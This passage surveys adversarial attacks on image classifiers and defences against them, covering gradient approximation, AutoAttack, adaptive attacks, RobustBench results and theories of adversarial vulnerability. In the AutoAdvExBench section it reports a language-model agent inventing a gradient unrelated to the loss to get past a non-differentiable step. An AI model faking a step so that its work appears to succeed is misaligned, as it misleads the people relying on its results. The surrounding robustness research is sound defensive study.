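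Athalye and colleagues supply one with a technique called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. If g is the filter and L the network's loss, the attacker computes L(g(x)) with the real filter, but treats the filter as if it returned its input unchanged when computing the gradient:

∇ₓ L(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ L(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

For the pixel above, the filter outputs 96, and backpropagation gives the network's gradient at 96. Suppose this gradient is positive. The attacker applies it to the original value, 109, and a step of 2 raises that value to 111. The filter still outputs 96, so the next gradient is the same and another step raises the value to 113. The filter now outputs 128, and the attacker gets a new gradient there.

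The approximation is reasonable because rounding moves a value by at most 16, so g(x) is close to x. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. If an operation's output doesn't resemble its input, the attacker needs a smooth function that imitates the operation. The real operation still has to be used in the forward computation. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth version in both the forward and backward computations, the attack failed completely against one defence and was many times less effective against another.

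Attacking thermometer encoding, another defence, required such a custom stand-in. The defence replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Each digit jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, and its derivative is zero on both sides. Athalye and colleagues replaced each jump with a ramp that begins at the threshold. The defence's designers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). The new attack reduced it to 0%.

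### Random choices and loops

One of the random defences rescales each ImageNet picture to a random size and pads it with zeros at a random position, which gives about 12,500 combinations. The designers wrote that an attack covering many of them would be "computationally impossible".

But the attacker doesn't have to go through them all. Expectation over Transformation, the remedy for random defences, estimates the average gradient from a sample:

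∇ₓ E[L(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) · Σ ∇ₓ L(tᵢ(x))

where the tᵢ are n random draws of the transformation. Suppose raising a certain colour value increases the loss under 60% of the transformations and lowers it by the same amount under the other 40%. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the value the wrong way 40% of the time. With 100 draws, this happens about 2% of the time. Against the resizing defence, averaging brought accuracy from 32.8% down to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network got the image wrong ten times out of ten.

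Some defences use a long search loop, g, to replace the input with a similar image that a generative model considers natural. An attacker can avoid differentiating through this loop by changing variables. The attacker picks a differentiable function h whose outputs the search leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and writes the image as x = h(z). The loss L(g(h(z))) then equals L(h(z)), which does not involve the search, so the attacker can follow ordinary gradients with respect to z while keeping h(z) close to the original picture.

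Defense-GAN, a defence for handwritten digits, runs a loop that searches for the closest image its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own outputs, which a perfect search would have returned unchanged. The real search was imperfect and altered them enough to make the attack fail. They then used a differentiable stand-in for the search, and this attack succeeded on 45% of the images. A stand-in also defeated PixelDefend, another defence with a loop, which had a claimed accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10.

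### Nine defences from one conference

Athalye and colleagues studied nine defences that the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted in 2018. They took those that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and attacked each under the rules its designers had chosen:

| Defence | Gradient problem | Data | Budget | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
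| Input filters, including rounding | shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 0% |
| Detector based on distances to neighbours | shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 5% |
| Random removal of neurons | stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 0% |
| PixelDefend | vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 (ℓ2) | 55% |
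| Adversarial training with PGD | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (ℓ∞) | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | none | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 (ℓ∞) | 15% |

The ℓ2 figures here are averages over the pixels, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 distances quoted earlier. Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of those as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partially broken. They could not reduce the accuracy of the other two below what their designers had claimed. For cascade adversarial training, this was mainly because its designers had tested it properly and claimed only 16% accuracy.

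Several designers had also combined their defence with adversarial training and reported higher accuracy. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy reported for thermometer encoding from 80% to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves alone. The combined network had trained against a weak attack adapted to the encoding and had learned to resist only that attack. An obfuscated gradient can therefore leave a network less robust than adversarial training alone would, because it also weakens the attack used in training. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

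### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five test results that suggest a masked gradient:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the weights succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images, although it could replace the whole picture.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples within the budget where the gradient attack found none.
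- A much larger budget does not make the attack succeed more often.

In each case, a search with less information or effort does better than one with more, or extra freedom makes no difference, which should not happen if the stronger search is working. The thermometer encoding paper reported such a result. Adversarial examples transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

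A network can pass all five tests even if its gradient is unreliable. Athalye and colleagues warn that the list may not cover every case, and Popovic and colleagues objected in 2022 that passing such a checklist proves nothing. The tests compare attacks with one another, so the results look normal if all the attacks miss the same adversarial examples.

### AutoAttack

Poor settings are another reason why attacks fail. A tester who runs PGD has to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice makes the network look more robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, wanted a test that leaves the tester nothing to adjust. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings:

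- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD on a new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores;
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, also with nine target labels;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and may query the network 5,000 times per image.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. This matters because different attacks often succeed on different images. Two attacks that each reduce accuracy to 50% could together reduce it to anywhere between 50% and 0%.

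Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the budget, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. With a budget of 8, the step can shrink from 16 to 1 by step 70. This lets the search explore the allowed range with large steps before settling on a peak in the loss with smaller ones. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, as momentum.

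The new loss addresses a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose a network gives three labels the raw scores 3, 2 and 1, with the first label correct. Its probability is 0.67. If someone multiplies all scores by 100, the network still makes exactly the same decisions, but the probability of the correct label is now so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy becomes zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein instead use the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the raw scores):

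DLR(x, y) = − ( Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i ) / ( Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎ )

where Z₍₁₎ is the highest score and Z₍₃₎ the third highest. In the example it is −(3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(300 − 200)/(300 − 100) = −0.5 after it. It becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong answer. The targeted runs use a variant with a slightly different denominator.

This problem occurs in published networks. A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and others classified 81.3% of unaltered images correctly. Auto-PGD lowered its accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with the targeted version of the new loss. Dividing the network's scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective. Across the 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left 54.8% accuracy on average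 and Auto-PGD left 54.0%. When Croce and Hein switched Auto-PGD to the new loss, the average fell to 48.5%.

AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy below the designers' reported figures for 48 of 49 published networks without random components. The gap exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the one exception, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the designers had obtained with an attack that used 180 restarts and needed far more computation. The largest drop was for an MNIST network, from a reported 64.25% to zero. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

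On their MNIST network, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.6%, while the two versions of Auto-PGD each reduced it to 90.6%. An attack that doesn't use gradients beat two that do, which is the second of the five warning signs, yet the network is plainly robust to a large degree. Some gradient masking is expected because the network's filters don't respond to dark pixels. The warning sign means that the gradient attacks overstate robustness, here by about two percentage points.

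### Attacks designed for one defence

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It is not tailored to the defence being tested, and an adaptive attack, which somebody designs after studying that defence, can often lower the network's accuracy further.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that hardly any papers on defences tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, although almost all of these had already been tested against adaptive attacks. For most, they reduced accuracy to that of an undefended network. The paper covers every defence they originally selected, so they did not pick easy targets after the fact.

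Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers and as close as possible to plain gradient descent on a well-chosen loss. When a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two it depended on. When a defence tried to detect adversarial examples, they often took a normal picture of another class and altered the input until its features at some inner layer matched that picture's, which left little for the detector to detect. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had maximised a loss that measured success poorly, so even a perfect search would have missed adversarial examples.

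k-Winners-Take-All is one of the thirteen. In each layer, the network keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive, the output jumps, and the gradient at one point is almost useless at the next. Its designers intended this. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and in Croce and Hein's tests FAB, which relies on gradients, did not fool the network on a single image. Square Attack left only 20.4%, and AutoAttack as a whole 18.5%. RobustBench now gives 7.4% for the same network, after a test that ran Square Attack with 30 restarts. It also points to an adaptive evaluation that left 0.16% on a different network with this defence. The designers' figure was therefore too high by at least 45 points.

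Tramèr and colleagues claim only that nobody has shown the ideas behind the thirteen defences to work, not that the ideas are worthless. Their main conclusion is that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have been enough for all thirteen.

### Can a language model write the attack?

A language model that could read a defence's code and write a suitable attack would overturn that conclusion. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how close models had come in *AutoAdvExBench*. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which use similar ideas but have cleaner code, written for teaching. The model received the code and 1,000 images and had to return altered images within the budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on the altered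 images was less than half its accuracy on the originals.

Their agent, a program that lets a language model run code and read the results, first gets the defended network to run, then makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful, and finally extends that attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent broke 75% of the teaching exercises and 13% of the real defences. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it broke 54% and 21%. The 13% is uncertain because the paper gives the count as six of 51 in one place and nine in another. On either count, success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defences.

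With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and succeeded with the one-step attack on 13 and with PGD on 11. Most of the failures therefore came from handling the code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the software library TensorFlow, because the models kept calling functions that this version lacks. The agent also never found the right fix for an obfuscated gradient, which Tramèr and colleagues consider the hard part of the work. In one case, the model got round an operation without a derivative by inventing a gradient unrelated to the loss.

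Even when the agent broke a defence, that doesn't show it can devise adaptive attacks. Other researchers had already published attacks on some of these defences, although giving the model the relevant paper did not help it much. Gradient-free searches also break many defences. Both Claude models have since been superseded, so these percentages describe what agents could do in early 2025.

### Where robust accuracy stands

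Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust networks, to establish which defences work. Its standard test is AutoAttack. They agree with Tramèr and colleagues that nobody can standardise adaptive attacks, so they restrict which networks they admit, to keep out defences that merely disable gradient-based attacks. They also flag results that may be unreliable and accept better attacks from outsiders. The ranking therefore lists two figures for each network: its accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced.

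In April 2026, the best network for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 had a robust accuracy of 73.7% and classified 93.7% of unaltered images correctly. The best robust accuracy in late 2020 was 65.9%. The network of Mądry and colleagues is now at 44.0%, only about three points below what they reported, after eight years of new attacks. An ordinarily trained network scores 0.0%. On ImageNet, testers usually allow a budget of 4/255. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of the one network that Croce and Hein tested at this budget in 2020 to 27.6%, and by mid-2024 the best networks had reached a robust accuracy of about 59.6%.

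The two columns are most informative where they differ. MeanSparse is an operation that people can add to a finished network to suppress small variations of its internal features around their mean, much as the rounding filter suppresses small variations in colour. Another addition, Stable Neural ODE, replaces part of a network with a differential equation. The table compares four networks with and without an addition:

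| Addition and data | Without it, best known attack | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, top network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10, earlier network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable Neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each addition seems to help under AutoAttack, but the best known attack shows that each network is slightly less robust than it was without the addition. For MeanSparse, the better attack was Auto-PGD with a differentiable approximation used in the backward pass, the remedy from 2018. For Stable Neural ODE, it included adversarial examples computed on the original network and transferred to the modified one. AutoAttack's figures are fairly reliable for ordinary networks with adversarial training, but much less reliable for any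 network with a component that interferes with the gradient.

Only a proof can give a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein report on a digit classifier whose designers proved that it correctly classifies at least 93.32% of the test digits under every ℓ∞ change of up to 0.3. When AutoAttack was run on it, 93.96% were still classified correctly. The true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, and no future attack can change that. For CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists a network with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.7% of unaltered images correctly. The networks at the top of RobustBench's ranking have only an upper limit, with no comparable proof.

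### Would larger networks close the gap?

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They asked whether more computation would solve the problem. To find out, they trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights against ten-step PGD, on up to 100 million artificial pictures from image generators, and fitted a formula of this form to the loss:

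L(N, D) = A / Nᵃ + B / Dᵇ + E

N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training pictures. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, and E is what remains however large they get. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the artificial pictures resemble real ones.

The formula helped them match the previous record with 20% less computation for training and 70% less for running the network, and then beat it by about three points with a larger network and 300 million pictures. It also predicts slow progress that levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. Their best network used a little over 10²¹, so this estimate extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and it assumes that training methods stay the same. The exact figure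 of 90% is less certain than the conclusion that relying on scale alone is hopeless.

They also showed people the images with which AutoAttack had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack is also about 90%. They judged that the other 10% of the altered images no longer fit their original labels. In one, the perturbation had changed a horse so much that people no longer recognized it as one. The study was small, and its agreement with the predicted plateau could be partly a coincidence. If the estimate is right, about 10 of the 26 points that the best network loses under attack are not the network's mistakes, and a network could reach 100% robust accuracy at this budget only by giving some answers that people reject.

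This undermines the assumption that a budget of 8/255 leaves the correct label unchanged, at least for pictures as small as those in CIFAR-10. The assumption fails most often on the best networks. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments by Gaziv and others in which adversarial examples fooled people more easily when the attacked network was robust.

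## Why do neural networks have adversarial examples?

Adversarial examples could come from faults, such as overfitting, that better training will remove. They could also come from patterns that help a network classify ordinary pictures, in which case the network can't stop using those patterns without losing something useful. The main explanations differ on this point, so they also differ on what a successful attack reveals about a model.

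### Many tiny changes add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks are instead too linear. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so a perturbation δ changes its output by

w · (x + δ) − w · x = w · δ

Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker increases a linear model's output the most by moving every input value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. With n values and weights of average size m, the output increases by εmn, which grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε.

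A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has a size of 0.01 and ε is 8/255. If all the changes match the signs of their weights, the output moves by

3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

If the changes have the same size but random signs, they mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The attack is therefore about 55 times as strong as typical noise of the same size. This ratio is √n, so it rises to 388 for a photograph with 150,528 values. If the output is the log-odds of a label, a shift of 0.96 lowers that label's probability from 60% to 36%.

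Although deep networks are nonlinear overall, they consist largely of parts that are linear over wide ranges, such as ReLUs, because such parts are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of their one-step attack as evidence that this linearity is enough to make networks vulnerable. The attack also made a classifier without hidden layers misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits at a budget of 0.25, so adversarial examples don't require depth. Training with random noise helped little. A maxout network trained with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial digits, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary one and 17.9% for one trained on adversarial examples.

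This explanation is incomplete because the evidence for the correct label can add up in the same way. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which each picture is either all black, with values near −1, or all white, with values near +1. With 3,072 weights of 0.01, the score is about −31 or +31, so shifting it by 0.96 does not change the label. Having many inputs is therefore not enough to make a classifier fragile. The classifier must also give weight to patterns that barely differ between the classes, and linearity does not explain why it would. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves point out that a deep network, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that stays constant around each training picture.

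A related geometric explanation is that natural pictures fill only a thin region of the space of possible pictures, and networks behave unpredictably outside it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that this can't be the full explanation, because Stutz and others found adversarial examples inside the region too. Its own explanation is that the set of pictures a network assigns to a concept has too many dimensions, and it suggests that removing adversarial examples may require shrinking that set.

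### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why networks give weight to faint patterns, which is that these patterns predict the label. A feature, in their definition, is any function f that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

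E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

and robustly useful if it keeps a non-negative correlation with the label after the worst allowed change:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ 0

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards every useful feature, robust or not. An attacker can then reverse the non-robust features without visibly changing the picture.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on adversarial examples with the wrong labels. They took each training picture, chose a target label t, and perturbed the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as t. They then stored the altered picture with t as its label. In one version they chose t at random. In the other, t depended on the true class, so that, for example, every cat carried the label "deer". Finally they trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested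 it on unaltered pictures with correct labels:

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target fixed by true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups a subset of ImageNet into a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had an ℓ2 size of 0.5, or about 2.3 colour steps per value if spread evenly.

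To a person, nearly every picture in the altered sets looks mislabeled. A network that learned nothing from the last set would get about 10% of the CIFAR-10 test right by guessing. One that learned what a person sees would score close to zero, because it would call every cat a deer. The new network got 43.7%, so it must have learned from the perturbations. Because what it learned also worked on clean pictures, the perturbations must have contained patterns that occur in real deer.

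Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training picture x, they started from an unrelated picture and changed it until the last inner layer of an adversarially trained network gave nearly the same numbers as for x. They then gave the new picture x's label. A network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both clean and attacked test pictures. When they built the data with an ordinary network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The same architecture and training method can therefore produce a robust or a fragile network, depending on the data.

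The theory also accounts for transfer, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the wrongly labelled pictures. Architectures that scored higher on the clean test were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by adversarial examples made for the original network.

### The published replies

The journal *Distill* published comments from several researchers who repeated or extended these experiments. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations also contain weak traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially uncorrelated with them. But an attack towards "cat" raises it slightly and an attack towards "dog" lowers it, and a network can learn from the resulting small correlation. A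 linear classifier that used only robust features reached 23.5% after training on the random-label pictures, well above the 10% expected by chance. On the fixed-label pictures it reached 6.8%, below chance, because there the robust features point to the wrong label. The 63.3% therefore overstates how much a network can learn from fragile features alone, but this objection does not apply to the 43.7%.

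Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the pictures are not perturbed. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, and it reached 63.1% accuracy on the test set. He then kept only the 18,768 training pictures that it misclassified, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. Wallace concluded that this experiment and the earlier one with perturbed pictures are both cases of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs, because the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them.

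In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the comparison but think it supports their view. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog, a new network trained on that label learns that green backgrounds go with frogs, which is often true. Distillation can produce an accurate network only if the features it passes on are useful. This is a good reply, but Wallace's result shows that learning from wrong labels, the most surprising part of the experiment, doesn't depend on adversarial perturbations.

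Nakkiran looked for adversarial examples without useful features. His attack pushes a picture towards the target label on one network while keeping ten other networks, trained separately on the same task, on the correct label. He then repeated the wrong-label experiment with a budget of 8/255 and each class relabelled as the next one in the list:

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Trained on the examples: correct on clean test | Trained on the examples: gives the next class |
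|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

When trained on Nakkiran's examples, the new network learned to match what people see in the pictures with the wrong labels. These examples seem to exploit quirks of one network, which he calls bugs. Even with PGD, the new network gave the next class more often than the correct one. Under his ℓ2 budget of 2.5, it gave the correct class more often, 33.2% of the time compared with 27.3% for the next class. So how much a network learns from visible versus fragile features depends on the attack.

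An experiment with black squares and white squares shows how adversarial examples can arise from training. The pictures had a little pixel noise, and 10% of them had the wrong label. A linear classifier can solve this task and withstand any change of up to 0.9. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data. But once it had fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training pictures, including the mislabelled ones, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its answer on nearly every test picture. To fit an isolated wrong label among correct ones, a network must change its answer over a very short distance.

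Engstrom and colleagues replied that they claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs will not remove those. The experiments support this narrower claim well, but the definition of a feature is less convincing. Nakkiran calls it vacuous because every data set has non-robust features under it. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, shows that combining a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one also meets the definition. Engstrom and colleagues agree, but point out that such a combination can't explain the 43.7% accuracy, because the attack would reverse only the useless part, and the useful part would teach the new network the wrong label.

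*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the idea of Ilyas and colleagues to medical images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test pictures on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to fragile features that mislead the ordinary networks. It also cites a 2023 argument that these features are useful only to networks trained on labels. If so, the features would be less a property of the data than Ilyas and colleagues suggest.

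### Too little data

Schmidt and others argued in 2018 that robust classification needs far more training data than ordinary classification. Their model has two classes, each a cloud of points around a centre, with the two centres opposite each other.

Suppose a picture has 10,000 values. At the centre of the first class, each value is +1 or −1, and at the centre of the second, all the signs are reversed. Each picture is the centre of its class plus noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each value. A simple classifier uses one training picture from the first class as its list of weights. A new picture from that class gets a score of about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. The classifier is right whenever this score is positive, which happens more than 99.9% of the time.

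An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 20,300, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. Most of that sum comes from noise in the training picture, which strengthens the attack but doesn't help identify the class. If the classifier averages 25 training pictures, much of the noise cancels, so the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,800 and the classifier is almost always right. Schmidt and others proved that, in a setting where one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in the picture.

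Bartoldson and colleagues found that extra data helps in practice, but the plateau they predict suggests that data alone won't solve the problem. The altered training set of Ilyas and colleagues is also a problem for the data-shortage explanation. It has no more pictures than the original, yet ordinary training on it produces a fairly robust network. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because an adversarially trained network had already selected which patterns to keep. Still, the shortage seems to depend on what the pictures contain as well as how many there are.

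### A conflict between accuracy and robustness

Tsipras and others (2019) described a classification problem in which no amount of data would help. One input feature agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of the many other features is almost useless by itself, because its average is shifted only slightly toward the label and its noise is much larger.

Suppose there are 10,000 weak inputs, each with an average of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each input by 0.06 can shift every average from +0.03 to −0.03, which lowers this classifier's accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong input stays at 95%, provided that this input is +1 or −1 and the attacker can change it by less than 1. Tsipras and others proved that, in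 this setting, any classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% accuracy under this attack.

The model explains why adversarial training can lower ordinary accuracy. But the conflict between accuracy and robustness follows from how the model's inputs are set up, and there is no proof that photographs have the same structure. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar problem in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. Only adversarial training finds it, whereas ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile.

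Some results on real pictures also weaken the claim. On MNIST, adversarial training lowered the error of Goodfellow and colleagues' network on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and that of a larger network from 1.14% to about 0.78%. On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has fallen from about eight percentage points for Mądry and colleagues' network to less than two for the best robust network of 2026. That network is much larger and was trained on far more pictures, so the loss hasn't necessarily disappeared, but it is much smaller than the first results suggested.

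### Features that share neurons

In superposition, a network stores more features in a layer than the layer has neurons. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the layer's activations, which is a particular mix of neurons. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold 100 features if their directions overlap. The overlap causes little trouble on ordinary inputs as long as few features are active at once, because the network can filter out the small false signals it creates.

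An attacker can make those false signals add up. Suppose the direction of one feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others, and the attacker can change each feature by at most 0.1. Changing the target feature directly raises its reading by 0.1, while changing the 50 others raises it by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. This is the same sum as in the linearity argument, applied to features instead of pixels. The many small weights are now the overlaps between features, which result from fitting more features into the network.

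*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) extended the experiment with networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Such a network stores more features when the features are rarer. As the number of features per neuron rose, the networks became easier to attack, except that their vulnerability dipped at the point where features formed pairs with exactly opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per neuron.

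In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of ImageNet networks with different degrees of adversarial training. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a few features at a time, which should be harder if many features overlap. The reconstruction error was smaller for more robust networks. This fits the theory, but the error is an indirect measure of superposition. They had no way to change superposition in a real network, so they could not show that it makes the network fragile.

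Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more exact predictions. Their small networks must say which of k classes has the most evidence in the input, after squeezing the input through a layer with m neurons. Because the task defines the correct answer exactly, they could check whether a perturbation had changed it. For an attack from class j to class k, the theory gives the best direction as

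δ ∝ Wₑᵀ (wₖ − wⱼ)

where Wₑ is the matrix that compresses the input and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions from which the network reads the two classes. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, where 1 would be a perfect match. When m was equal to k, so that every class could have its own direction, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

These networks also suggest why attacks transfer between networks. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. With strong correlations in the data, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred.

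Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common kind of image network, with a narrow layer before the final scores. They used the overlaps to predict how each attack would affect the classes other than its source and target, then compared these predictions with the actual effects. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two neurons in the narrow layer and 0.16 with ten. Without a narrow layer, it was 0.14 with little weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.79 with heavy weight decay.

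Ordinary networks are easy to fool even when these figures are low, meaning that overlap between their class directions predicts little about the attack. Overlap in earlier layers could still make them vulnerable, but these figures don't measure it. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition with fragile features. Elimadi trained small networks to reconstruct 100 features, 30 with a strong signal and 70 with a weak one. After adversarial training, the networks had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, so they had fewer features to store and needed less overlap. The set-up made this outcome likely, because the attack, with a budget of around 1, could easily wipe out a weak feature, which could never exceed 0.2. The experiment shows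 how the two explanations could fit together, but this still needs to be tested on real networks, with fragile features that are harder to tell apart.

### What robust networks look like inside

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made the first-layer weights of their digit classifier more localised and easier to interpret. Tsipras and others later found that the gradients of robust networks with respect to a picture look more meaningful to people. They tend to follow the outlines of the object, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* likewise reports that, for scans of organs, the maps of influential pixels are more anatomically meaningful for a robust network.

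Ilyas and colleagues explain this with two classes of points, each spread more widely in some directions than in others. The best classifier weights each direction by the distance between the class centres divided by the variance in that direction. Suppose the centres are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1), and the variances are 1 and 0.0025. The weights are then in the ratio 1/1 = 1 to 0.1/0.0025 = 40, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second direction, although the centres differ mainly along the first. The angle between the gradient and the line joining the centres is about 83 degrees.

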